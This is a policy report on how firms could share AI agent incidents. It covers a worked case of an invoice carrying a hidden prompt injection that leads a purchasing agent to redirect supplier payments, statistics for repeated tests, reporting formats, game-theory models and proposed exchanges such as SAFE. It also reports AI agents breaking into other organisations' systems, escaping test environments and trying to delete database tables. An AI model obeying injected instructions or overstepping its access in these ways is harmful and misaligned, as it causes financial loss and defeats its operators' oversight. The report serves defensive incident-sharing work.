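The test consists of a dummy accounts system with an invented supplier, a harmless copy of the invoice and a rule for deciding whether the agent passed. The agent passes if the supplier's record is unchanged and no payment to the new account is pending. The rule should depend on the agent's actions because its reply to the user is a poor guide to what it did, as the attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition showed.

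The retailer should add an ordinary invoice that the agent ought to pay. Otherwise, a useless agent that refuses every invoice would pass the test.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has started to publish guidance for tests of this kind. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes scripts that imitate prompt injection against a company's chatbot and let the user swap in a different model. As of May 2026, MITRE had not yet released the code but planned to. A chatbot that only answers questions is easier to test than an agent that pays suppliers, because the tester doesn't need to build a dummy accounts system.

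### Choosing a format

Security teams already exchange information in standard formats that other firms' software can read. The most established is STIX, which the standards body OASIS (2021) describes as a language for exchanging information about cyber threats. A companion standard, TAXII, carries STIX files from one system to another.

OASIS's *STIX 2.1* defines objects such as files, email addresses, attack patterns and recommended courses of action, which users can link together. The retailer could send the sender's address and the invoice's fingerprint, link both to a description of the attack, and mark how widely recipients may share the information. Another firm's mail filter could start searching for the address within minutes. Recipients can also record how many times they have seen the same indicator.

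STIX suits the hidden sentence less well. Its basic objects record facts about a network or a computer, but a sentence is dangerous only to an agent with certain permissions. In a post, the threat-intelligence company dogesec points out that STIX has no built-in object for a prompt and is awkward for describing what the targeted AI system could do. Dogesec shows how to add a custom object that holds the text, with a pattern that matches it word for word. An attacker can evade that pattern by rephrasing the sentence. In a later post, dogesec proposes attaching rules that use a language model to match the meaning. These rules should catch more variants, but they will probably also flag some innocent messages, and an attacker may be able to fool the model.

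For attack methods, firms can refer to ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. Each technique in *ATLAS* (2026) has a number, a description, the kinds of AI system it applies to and a label for how well established it is (feasible, demonstrated or realised). Agents are one of the listed kinds. If ten firms give the same technique number in their reports, an analyst can group the reports even when the firms describe the attack differently. MITRE now updates the catalogue every month, and Cunningham and Dotter count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from the latest phase of work.

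A recipient can't learn the retailer's permissions or how often the attack worked from a technique number. ATLAS also describes everything from an attacker's point of view, so it is a poor fit for incidents that no attacker directed, such as when coding agents tried to delete database tables or OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face.

FLARE-AI, the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built, accepts malfunctions as well as attacks. It requires only six items: who is reporting, which system failed, the type of flaw, a description, the impact and the time. People who report flaws told the researchers that long forms would deter them, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. The form therefore has up to 30 fields but shows only those that fit the case. Optional fields include steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical results and a session number that the developer can use to find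 its own logs. The finished report is a file that other software can read.

This is the closest match to what the retailer knows, but the required fields don't cover the agent's tools, its permissions or the missing check on payments. Longpre and colleagues' worked example describes the flaw's prevalence only as "uncommon", which is too vague for a recipient to plan a test around. The form sends reports to developers, security agencies and incident databases, so another retailer would learn of the case only if one of them passed it on. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) report in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched in July 2026 and delivered reports to only a few organisations.

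For now, the retailer would have to combine these formats. It could send the indicators in STIX, give the ATLAS number in its written description, and attach the test and the list of permissions as ordinary files. This would take more work than filling in one form, and recipients would have to read part of the report themselves.

### How many clean runs are enough?

A wholesaler receives the test, replaces the retailer's tool names with its own and runs the doctored invoice through a copy of its agent. The agent ignores the hidden sentence. Because the agent behaves partly at random, one clean run proves little, but many clean runs can put an upper limit on how often it fails.

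Suppose the agent fails with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above this limit, this many clean runs in a row would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The last column of the table shows why the limit matters when an attacker can keep trying.

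| Clean runs in a row | 3/n | Exact upper limit | Chance of at least one success in 100 attacks, if the rate is at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |

The wholesaler therefore needs about 300 clean runs to bring the upper limit down to 1 per cent. If the agent fails once, the number rises to about 473. If the wholesaler then changes the agent's instructions, it has to start counting again, and it should do the same after each model update.

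For a small firm, the cost of repeating a test depends mainly on whether a person has to take part in each run. If an employee spends five minutes resetting the dummy accounts and checking the result, 300 runs take 25 hours. A script could do this overnight for the price of the model's use, but somebody has to write it. A test that comes with a working script is therefore worth much more to a small firm than one that comes with only a written description.

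The sender can also reduce the work by reporting how often the attack succeeded. If it worked on half of the retailer's attempts, the wholesaler could conclude after five clean runs that its own agent is less vulnerable, because an equally vulnerable agent would pass all five only 3 per cent of the time. If it worked on one attempt in twenty, the wholesaler would need 59 clean runs to conclude the same.

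Even 300 clean runs are evidence only about the invoice tested. An attacker can reword the hidden sentence, and the new wording may have a much higher success rate. The wholesaler could spread its 300 runs over 30 wordings, but ten runs of each would leave an upper limit of 26 per cent on the success rate of any one wording. The limit for each wording matters because an attacker who finds the most effective of the 30 will keep using it.

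### Changing a control

A small firm can avoid most of this testing if it relies on a control outside the model. Suppose the wholesaler removes its agent's permission to edit bank details. It can then log in with the agent's credentials and try to make the change directly. Ordinary software applies a permission the same way every time, so one refusal is good evidence that this route is blocked. The wholesaler should also try other ways of redirecting money, such as creating a new supplier or typing a different account number into a single payment. It would learn more from a few attempts than from 300 runs of the model, and the result would still hold after the next model update.

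Removing a permission doesn't work when the agent needs it to do its job. A firm whose agent has to update supplier records could hold each change until an employee confirms it, or limit the agent to changes that move no money. If neither is practical, the firm depends on the model's behaviour and has to test that behaviour over repeated runs.

Software may eventually take over part of this step. *AIR* (2026) tests a system that detects an incident, repairs the damage where it can and then writes a rule to prevent a recurrence. The tests covered a coding agent, an agent that controls a physical body and an agent that operates a computer. One measure was whether the new rule stopped the same incident in later runs, which people judged by hand. *AIR* reports robust results for the coding agent. Protecting a different firm is harder because its tools and permissions differ, so it would still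 have to adapt the rule and test it.

The wholesaler can help the retailer and other firms by reporting its test results, even if its agent never failed. If ten firms each ran the test 30 times without a failure, each could rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent. Together, their 300 runs would rule out rates above 1 per cent, provided they all used the same model version, instructions and tools. If their set-ups differed, the pooled figure would describe only the average, and one badly configured agent could still be failing far more often. Firms whose agents passed have less reason to report back, and if only those with failures do, the attack will look more effective than it is.

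## Why do firms keep incidents to themselves?

The retailer pays to preserve the evidence, remove private data and write a test, but the finished test protects other firms. A simple game-theory model shows when a firm that cares only about its own profits would still do this work.

### The sharing game

Suppose two firms run similar agents, and each has had an incident the other could learn from. Writing up and sharing an incident costs a firm c and is worth b to the other firm. The table shows each firm's gain if c = $50,000 and b = $200,000.

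| | Firm B shares | Firm B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A shares | A gains $150,000, B gains $150,000 | A loses $50,000, B gains $200,000 |
| Firm A withholds | A gains $200,000, B loses $50,000 | Neither gains anything |

A is $50,000 better off withholding whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So in a single round neither firm shares, although each would have gained $150,000 if both had shared. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever b is greater than c.

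Firms that deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to behave better. Suppose that if either firm withholds, the other cuts it off for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value a firm puts on a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar now. Sharing in every round is then worth:

(b − c) + δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − δ)

A firm that withholds gets b in this round and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if:

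(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c ≥ b − δb, which simplifies to:

δ ≥ c/b

In the example, δ must be at least 0.25, so a firm should keep sharing if it values a dollar in the next round at 25 cents or more. This condition is easy to meet if the next round is a few months away. But if useful incidents come up only every five years and a firm discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, δ is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A 50 per cent chance that the other firm will have left by then lowers δ to about 0.30, which is only just enough.

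Even when δ is high enough, sharing may never start. If each firm expects the other to withhold, neither gains by going first.

Correlation makes the condition easier to meet, because a warning is worth more to a firm that probably has the same flaw. With the earlier formula, the chance that the other firm is exposed is p + r(1 − p). If p is 2 per cent and a warning saves an exposed firm about $392,000, then b is $200,000 when r is 0.5. The table shows what happens at other values of r.

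| Correlation r | Chance that the other firm is exposed | Value of the warning, b | Minimum δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | $7,800 | Sharing doesn't pay |
| 0.1 | 11.8% | $46,300 | Sharing doesn't pay |
| 0.2 | 21.6% | $84,700 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 51% | $200,000 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 90.2% | $353,700 | 0.14 |

Sharing within a group can be worthwhile at lower correlations. If ten firms all share, each receives nine write-ups for every one it produces, and the minimum δ at r = 0.1 falls to 0.12.

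All of this assumes that other firms notice when one of them withholds, which is often unrealistic. A firm that reports nothing may have had no incidents, or may have had some and missed them. Suppose the others detect withholding with probability m. A firm that withholds once saves c and has a probability m of losing all the future gains from sharing, so it keeps sharing only if:

c ≤ m × δ(b − c)/(1 − δ)

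Solving for δ gives:

δ ≥ c/[c + m(b − c)]

If the other firms always detect withholding, the minimum δ is again c/b, or 0.25 with the original figures. It rises to 0.40 if they detect half of all cases, and to 0.77 if they detect one in ten. If they never detect it, no firm that discounts the future at all will share. Outside researchers could find the posts that OpenAI's agents left on the German wiki, but a retailer's doctored invoice would leave no public trace. A group could try to expel members who stay silent for too long, but it would also expel some who had nothing to report.

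### Three economic models

The sharing game leaves out how much firms spend on security and whether they compete for customers. Economists have built models that include these factors and reached different conclusions.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. If one firm shares some of what it has learned, the other becomes safer. In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared security work protects the recipient as much as a dollar it spends itself. The table applies this version to two firms that would each spend $100,000 without sharing. Both firms end up equally secure in every row.

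| | Firm 1 spends | Firm 2 spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Both share half of their work | $66,700 | $66,700 |
| Only firm 2 shares half of its work | $50,000 | $100,000 |

In a model with two firms, both save a third if they are forced to share information. But firm 1 does best if it receives firm 2's information and shares none of its own. If firm 1 shared too, firm 2 would cut its own spending, and firm 1 would have less to learn from it. When each firm can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. This happens even though sharing costs nothing, so cheaper reporting forms alone wouldn't solve the problem.

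Gordon and colleagues propose that a sharing body charge each member for the other members' actual losses and pay each member a fixed subsidy. Each firm would then have a reason to protect the others, and the payments would cancel out on average if everyone behaved as intended. The body would need to verify every member's losses and know how much each firm's spending reduces its risk. That seems unrealistic for a flaw firms have only just discovered.

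The model also assumes that neither firm profits when the other suffers a breach. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) looks at firms that sell competing products. Each firm chooses its security spending and how much to share, then sets its price. A firm can lose customers if the information it shares leaks, but customers also have more confidence in a firm when they know its competitor shares security information with it.

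In this model, firms share more when their products are close substitutes. When firm 1 shares, firm 2's product becomes more attractive and firm 2 can raise its price, which lets firm 1 raise its own. Both firms gain more from this weaker price competition when their products are closer substitutes. Larger firms also share more, because they gain on more sales.

The result depends heavily on how customers react. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that firms sharing nothing would gain more from sharing a little than they would lose from possible leaks. If sharing made customers less confident, neither firm would share at all. Their main example is an information exchange for technology companies, whose corporate customers may pay attention to which companies join. A company that sells agents to banks might be in a similar position, but shoppers will probably never hear that a retailer joined a confidential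 exchange.

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, study protection, not information sharing, but their model explains why firms may wait for each other. Two airlines decide whether to screen luggage. In their numerical example, an airline that doesn't screen has a 20 per cent chance of loading a bomb itself. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a 10 per cent chance that a bomb arrives in a transferred bag. A bomb costs an airline 1,000 and screening costs 185. Airline A's expected costs are:

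| | Airline B screens | Airline B doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| Airline A screens | 185 | 285 |
| Airline A doesn't screen | 200 | 280 |

Airline A should screen if it expects B to screen, and otherwise shouldn't. An airline that trusts the other to screen has no reason to cheat, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. But if neither screens, each pays 280, and neither can reduce its cost by screening alone. Kunreuther and Heal point out that computer networks have a similar structure, since a hacker who reaches one machine can often reach the rest. The Drift theft worked partly this way, because Cloudflare's support records contained its customers' keys.

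The models differ mainly in how one firm's effort affects another's. In Gordon and colleagues' model, a firm can do less when its partner does more, so each waits for the other to do the work. In the other two, one firm's effort gives the other more reason to make its own. This happens through customers and prices in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, and through attacks that spread in Kunreuther and Heal's.

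If Gordon and colleagues are right, an exchange must keep rewarding its members or they will stop contributing. If sharing works more like luggage screening, one coordinated push might be enough, because other firms would join once enough had done so. Kunreuther and Heal suggest using regulation, taxes or industry associations to provide that push. For most deployers, Gordon and colleagues' model probably fits tested defences better, because these are expensive to produce and easy to copy. Luggage screening seems a better comparison for early warnings, since several firms may each see only part of an attack, and one firm's fragment is more useful when others contribute theirs.

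Laube and Böhme (2017) survey the research that followed in *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing*. They conclude that firms often share less than would be best for society because they act in their own interest. They also find that many theoretical papers assume sharing is beneficial, often without evidence to test the models. The three models above show what firms might do under particular assumptions, and none was designed for AI agents.

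### What a deployer risks by sharing

The c in the game stands for several costs, one of which is losing customers. Gal-Or and Ghose give the example of Egghead.com, an online retailer that hackers broke into in 2000 and that later went bankrupt, partly because of the backlash from customers. Companies worry about this with AI too. According to Fortune (2025), the Conference Board, a business research group, found that 38 per cent of S&P 500 companies had warned investors about reputational harm from AI, their main AI-related concern.

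These are costs of publicity, so a firm that shares a warning confidentially bears them only if the warning leaks. But even a small chance of a leak can be expensive. If publicity would cost the retailer $2 million and there is a 2 per cent chance of a leak, the expected cost is $40,000, or most of the $50,000 in the example. Leaks from sharing bodies do happen. Gal-Or and Ghose report that someone intercepted documents from the CERT Coordination Center and published details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software. They also report that a security company, NGSS, cut its ties with CERT in 2003, claiming that CERT had passed NGSS's findings to potential competitors.

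Investors may also lose confidence. Gordon and colleagues cite research showing that some security breaches significantly reduced the victims' market value. For AI incidents, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that share prices react less when the company has already disclosed the relevant AI risk. That gives firms a reason to publish general warnings in advance, but no added reason to admit that something went wrong.

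Sharing can also help a rival. Another retailer would get a free defence that the first retailer paid to develop, and might learn how its competitor handles suppliers. If a breach at the rival would send customers to the first retailer, a warning that prevents the breach also costs the first retailer those sales. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this motive but leave it out of their model to focus on less obvious ones. It is a problem for firms that deploy agents, because the firms most likely to have the same flaw may be competitors that bought the same software for the same job.

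The people who understand an incident best are usually still repairing the damage when a warning would be most useful. If three employees spend a five-day week on the write-up at $700 a day each, the retailer pays $10,500, and its own repairs may take longer. It could send a two-line warning first for almost nothing. Other firms would learn less from the warning, but the ratio c/b might still be lower than for a full report.

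Contracts can prevent a firm from sharing incident details even when it wants to. A deployer may have agreed to keep details of its supplier's product confidential, or to get permission before discussing a security problem. The supplier has its own customers to consider and may refuse permission. The deployer could leave out the names of the model and connector involved, but other firms need those details to work out whether they are exposed.

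Legal risk is another reason for firms to keep incidents to themselves. Lawyers Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that others may now compare a company's incident disclosures with what it tells investors and customers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that US officials discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could disclose attacks without fearing legal consequences.

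### What companies tell their investors

Incidents that firms keep secret are hard to count, so researchers can instead take incidents that are already public and check whether the companies involved mentioned them to investors.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 listed US companies. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports. For each incident, they searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company filed over the following 12 months.

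| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general language was often only loosely relevant, and it covered both the technology and the type of harm in just 84 of the 278 cases. The few incidents that companies did disclose mostly had financial or legal consequences. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving subsidiary Cruise. To check whether their search had missed any disclosures, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the other incidents and found none.

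The other 300 incidents were already public, so their absence from securities filings doesn't show that companies hid them. US companies generally have to tell investors only what a reasonable investor would consider important. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, and few single mistakes by a chatbot would matter much to shareholders in companies that large. The study also left out press releases, company blogs and calls with investors, and many of the incidents had nothing to do with security. A deployer can't learn much about other firms' incidents from their securities filings, but the filings don't show what companies told each other privately.

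Allmendinger and colleagues found much the same in a larger sample, where companies themselves reported only 33 of 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 per cent. The two studies aren't independent, because both use the AI Incident Database and large technology companies dominate both samples. Neither includes companies that weren't publicly traded, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic.

In the larger study, companies had warned of the relevant type of risk before an incident in 58 per cent of cases where they supplied the AI system, 38 per cent where they both supplied and used it, and 24 per cent where they only used it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about product defects, which can miss risks specific to AI. Chincholikar and Chawla's sample has only 14 incidents in which a company operated a system it had not developed, too few to show whether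 deployers are also less open after an incident.

General warnings are becoming more common. In 2022, 68 per cent of incidents involved a type of risk that the company didn't disclose either before or after the incident. In the first half of 2026, the share was 26 per cent. This doesn't mean companies are admitting to more incidents. Meta's annual report of January 2026 lists prompt injection and other problems with AI agents as possibilities. Allmendinger and colleagues note that when Meta added agents to its warnings, it didn't acknowledge that the risk had already materialised.

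### Do security staff share anyway?

Some supporters of SAFE, the proposed incident exchange, think firms are more willing to share than this suggests. Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy head of information security, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that firms "want to share". According to Axios, the alliance behind SAFE is counting on security staff's habit of exchanging threat information, though the proposal gives members no formal legal protection.

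The sharing game partly supports this view. An analyst who sends a suspicious address to a friend at another company spends a few minutes, so c is close to zero. The two may exchange information every week, which makes δ high, and each soon notices if the other never contributes. Their messages wouldn't appear in a securities filing. Private warnings can also come well before public disclosure, as Irregular says its own did in Google's case.

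However, Nvidia helped propose SAFE, so Soriano has an interest in describing it as popular. Supporting a draft is also much easier for a firm than reporting its own failure. Irregular was contacting its own customers, which is an easier decision than warning a competitor.

Informal exchange probably works best for indicators and attack methods, which an analyst can describe without revealing much about the employer. Root causes are harder to share informally because the traces and permissions that explain them may contain customers' data or details a supplier considers confidential. To share these, an analyst would usually need approval from managers or lawyers, who have less to gain from the analyst's friendships. Informal warnings also go to people security staff already know, so they are unlikely to reach a small retailer that has a purchasing agent but no security team.

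## Where can firms share agent incidents today?

A retailer that decides to warn others about the doctored invoice needs to reach firms with the same weakness. Those firms could be in any industry and may share only a connector or a permission setting with the retailer. No exchange is organised around shared components like these. Existing channels mostly group firms by industry, by country or by whether they train models. A group of technology companies has proposed an exchange that would cover AI agents in general.

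### SAFE, a proposed exchange for agents

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would come closest to what the retailer needs, but it is still a proposal. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote the first draft, which the Linux Foundation published for comment on 4 August 2026. That was two weeks after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

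All five companies belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that Nvidia launched in July. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* puts the alliance's membership at more than 120 organisations. Most of the members named there sell software or security products, but some, such as Visa, Uber and Capital One, also have large businesses of their own where they could use agents.

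According to Axios, members would have to report three kinds of incident: an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation, it breaches confidential information, or it keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. A firm would have to report even if it believed the agent was in a simulation. The table shows how these rules would apply to cases from 2025 and 2026 and to the invoice.

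| Case | Would a member have to report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Yes | They entered another organisation's systems without permission |
| Gemini breaks into three companies during a test | Yes | A mistaken belief about the test environment is no excuse |
| An intruder uses tokens stolen from Drift | Unclear | The intruder took confidential records by using an AI product's tokens, without any AI system misbehaving |
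| Coding agents try to delete database tables | Only if it counts as a reportable near miss | The tables belonged to the firm itself and it lost nothing |
| The purchasing agent obeys the doctored invoice | Probably not | The agent changed the retailer's own records, with permission to do so |

If Axios' list is complete, SAFE's rules would not cover perhaps the most likely incident for an ordinary deployer, in which someone tricks an agent into harming the firm that runs it. The rules fit the summer's escapes from test environments much better, as expected given when the alliance wrote them. The retailer could presumably still report the invoice voluntarily. Adding a fourth kind of incident, in which an agent follows an outsider's instructions and causes a loss, would cover such cases.

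Members would also have to report what Axios calls "certain near misses", and the workload would depend heavily on which ones count. NVIDIA reports that Uber's monitoring system handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. If one session in 100,000 produced a reportable near miss, Uber alone would have about two a day, or 730 a year. Writing a full report on each would overwhelm both Uber and the exchange. A rule that covered only new types of near miss, or those that only one check had kept from becoming serious, would be more manageable.

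Members would keep nine categories of evidence for each reportable event, including prompts, traces, permissions and human approvals. TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*, an unsigned commentary, argues that such a list also determines which incidents an institution can see, because it will hardly notice an event that leaves none of this evidence. That would be a particular problem for a small retailer that rents its agent as a finished service, since the supplier may hold most of the records.

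### How fast SAFE would be

The draft sets five deadlines. A member would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours if there was a credible exposure of their data. It would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary findings within 30 days and give an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the 30-day publication is subject to security, legal and investigative constraints, so a firm whose lawyers are cautious could probably delay it.

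If the retailer discovered the theft on a Friday, it would call the real supplier that day and report to SAFE by the following Thursday. Other retailers with the same weakness are not yet "affected" in the ordinary sense of the word, so they would hear nothing until SAFE had read the report and sent a warning. All five deadlines apply to members, and none limits how long SAFE may take to do this.

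Four business days can therefore mean six calendar days before SAFE receives the facts. In the earlier example with 50 exposed firms, if detection takes one day, sharing six and repair one, about 37 firms would be saved in a 30-day campaign and none in a five-day campaign.

In July 2026, Anthropic could have met SAFE's deadline and still reported too late to help the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic had identified its three incidents by Friday 24 July, so its report to SAFE would have been due by 30 July. The institute's incident, which mostly involved an Anthropic model, was over by 28 July.

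SAFE's duty to notify affected organisations might have helped more. It would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face as soon as possible about the relay that OpenAI's agents set up on the site on 26 May, more than six weeks before the July intrusion. But a firm can give this notice only if it knows what its agents are doing, and OpenAI often didn't.

Splitting the confidential report in two would be a simple change. A member could send a two-line alert within hours, naming the model, connector and permission involved, and send the evidence within four business days. The exchange could forward the alert immediately, marked as unconfirmed.

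### What SAFE would publish, and who would run it

SAFE's staff would look for controls that fail repeatedly across incidents and recommend fixes that members could test themselves. The reviews would cover the whole set-up, including the model, its tools, the monitoring, the people involved and the suppliers. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* reports that Microsoft, an alliance member, has already released RAMPART, software that turns findings from incidents into repeatable checks. A shared library of such checks would save the wholesaler in the earlier example much of the work of rebuilding the retailer's test.

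The draft recommends that no single vendor or part of the industry control the findings. Government agencies could attend as observers without a say in decisions. On 2 September Nvidia handed the whole alliance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The handover makes it less likely that Nvidia will steer the exchange, but it doesn't settle who would store the reports, who would read them or who would pay for the analysts.

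OpenAI and Anthropic were outside the alliance in August, and The Stack's *Nvidia moves Open Security Alliance to Linux Foundation* reported that they still hadn't joined after the move. They don't seem to object to working with the foundation, since both support Akrites, its project for repairing flaws in widely used open-source software, according to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*. But their absence would weaken SAFE considerably, because many deployers' agents run on their models and their own incidents in 2026 were among the most informative. Deployers could still report incidents involving Claude or GPT models, but SAFE would have no agreed way of getting logs from Anthropic or OpenAI.

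In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments. It invited readers to comment on the draft and join the alliance, but had no form for reporting an incident.

### The aviation system behind SAFE

Nvidia's Boitano told Axios that SAFE is modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and had NASA take over collecting the reports the next year, because pilots would be more candid with an agency that couldn't punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats whether a regulator or a non-regulatory agency should receive reports as one of the main design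 questions.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report their mistakes and any hazards they notice to NASA. Analysts read each report and may call the reporter for details. They then detach the part of the form with the reporter's name and return it as proof of filing, so NASA keeps no record of who wrote the report. NASA removes other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

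TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* credits the system's success to NASA's custody of the data, the removal of names and the immunity that reporters receive, and says that no reporter's identity has ever leaked. It calls the immunity statutory, but the protection comes from the FAA's own regulations and policy, and it is limited. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported within ten days, didn't break the rule deliberately and has had no violation in the previous five years.

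| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | SAFE, as drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individual pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew | Member organisations |
| Who receives reports | NASA, which cannot punish anyone | SAFE, with the holder of the data still to be settled |
| Names | NASA removes them before publication | The first report is confidential, but members would later publish findings |
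| Protection | The FAA waives penalties for reporters who qualify | None |
| Reports so far | About 2 million | None |

SAFE can't offer the same immunity as the FAA. The FAA can promise immunity because it is the body that would otherwise fine the pilot or suspend the licence. A retailer that reports an incident may face action from several regulators and from its customers, suppliers and insurer, and an industry group has no power over any of them. TinyFish quotes the draft's acknowledgement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and concludes that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records a firm kept for SAFE and that firms will act accordingly.

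That problem is serious, but TinyFish slightly overstates it, because a court can often demand records from a firm that hasn't joined any exchange. SAFE would add to the risk mainly by making firms keep traces they would otherwise delete and by producing a written analysis of what went wrong. Joining would add less risk for a firm that already stores its traces for its own investigations.

Reports of agent incidents would also be harder to anonymise than pilots' reports. Thousands of pilots might have misread the same altitude instruction, so a report without a name, date or flight number could be about any of them. But there is only one platform as prominent as Hugging Face for sharing AI models, and only a handful of developers whose models could have broken into it, so anyone who follows the news would recognise both parties. Ordinary deployers would be easier to disguise, because many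 firms use agents for the same tasks, such as processing invoices.

NASA's other advantage is the number of reports it receives. Mitiga, a security company, puts the total at roughly 2 million since the 1970s, or about 40,000 a year. Suppose that one report in 500 involves a particular hazard. NASA would receive about 80 such reports a year, enough to notice a pattern. If SAFE had 120 members and each filed two reports a year, it would receive one such report about every two years. SAFE would need many more members, or many reports of near misses, before its analysts could find recurring failures as NASA's do.

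### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Large developers already have a private channel. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about risks from the most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot.

The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that someone could exploit, such as a way around a model's safeguards. Threats include attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a weapon. The agreement restricts what recipients may do with the information, so that a company can warn a competitor about a flaw without giving that competitor information to use in its products.

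This works for some of the information that deployers need. If Anthropic found a prompt injection that also worked on GPT models, it could tell OpenAI privately, and a fix would reach OpenAI's customers without any action on their part. But the Forum admits only companies that develop frontier models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also deploy agents in their own large businesses, but a bank or retailer that only uses another company's model can't join. It would have to tell the model's developer and hope that the developer passed the warning on. The agreement also wasn't designed to cover problems on the deployer's side, such as a purchasing agent with too many permissions.

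Little public evidence shows how well the channel works. All four developers whose models got out during Irregular's tests took part in the pilot, but according to public accounts, they learned of the problem from Irregular or from OpenAI's announcement. Members may have exchanged undisclosed warnings, but any such warnings came too late to prevent a series of similar incidents between April and July.

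### Industry sharing centres

For most deployers, the most practical channel is an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a body through which firms in one industry exchange threat information. In 1998, the US government began encouraging industries to set these up. There are now ISACs for banks, hospitals, electricity companies, software firms, retailers and hotels. Members usually pay a fee that rises with their revenue.

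In the invoice case, the retailer's security team would post a message to the retail ISAC's members or send it to the ISAC's analysts, who can pass it on without naming the source. The message would carry a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a widely used set of labels that limit who may see information. "Red" restricts the message to the people taking part in the exchange, "amber" to recipients' own organisations and clients who need to know, and "green" to the wider security community. Anyone may publish information marked "clear". The ISAC might also send the thief's email address and the invoice's fingerprint in a data feed that members' mail filters can read automatically.

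ISAC members can share incident information within an hour, compared with SAFE's four business days, and don't have to wait for a complete explanation. ISACs also have rules, staff and working relationships that a new exchange would need years to build.

ISACs are less suited to sharing root causes. They usually describe attacks, so they are already set up to share the sentence hidden in the invoice. They are less likely to be set up to share a set of permissions, a trace or a test that recipients can run on their own agents. When an agent deletes a database by mistake, there is no attacker, and an analyst who watches for criminals may not see the incident as the ISAC's concern.

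ISACs' sector boundaries also fit agent incidents badly. Suppose ten of the 50 firms exposed to the invoice attack are retailers, and four of those ten, including the victim, belong to the retail ISAC. A warning sent through the ISAC reaches three other exposed firms and misses 46. Those 46 might include a hospital, a builder and a law firm that use the same accounts connector. ISACs do pass information to each other, so more of these firms may eventually hear about the attack. An amber label can slow this down, because a firm that receives the message needs the sender's permission before it tells the connector's supplier.

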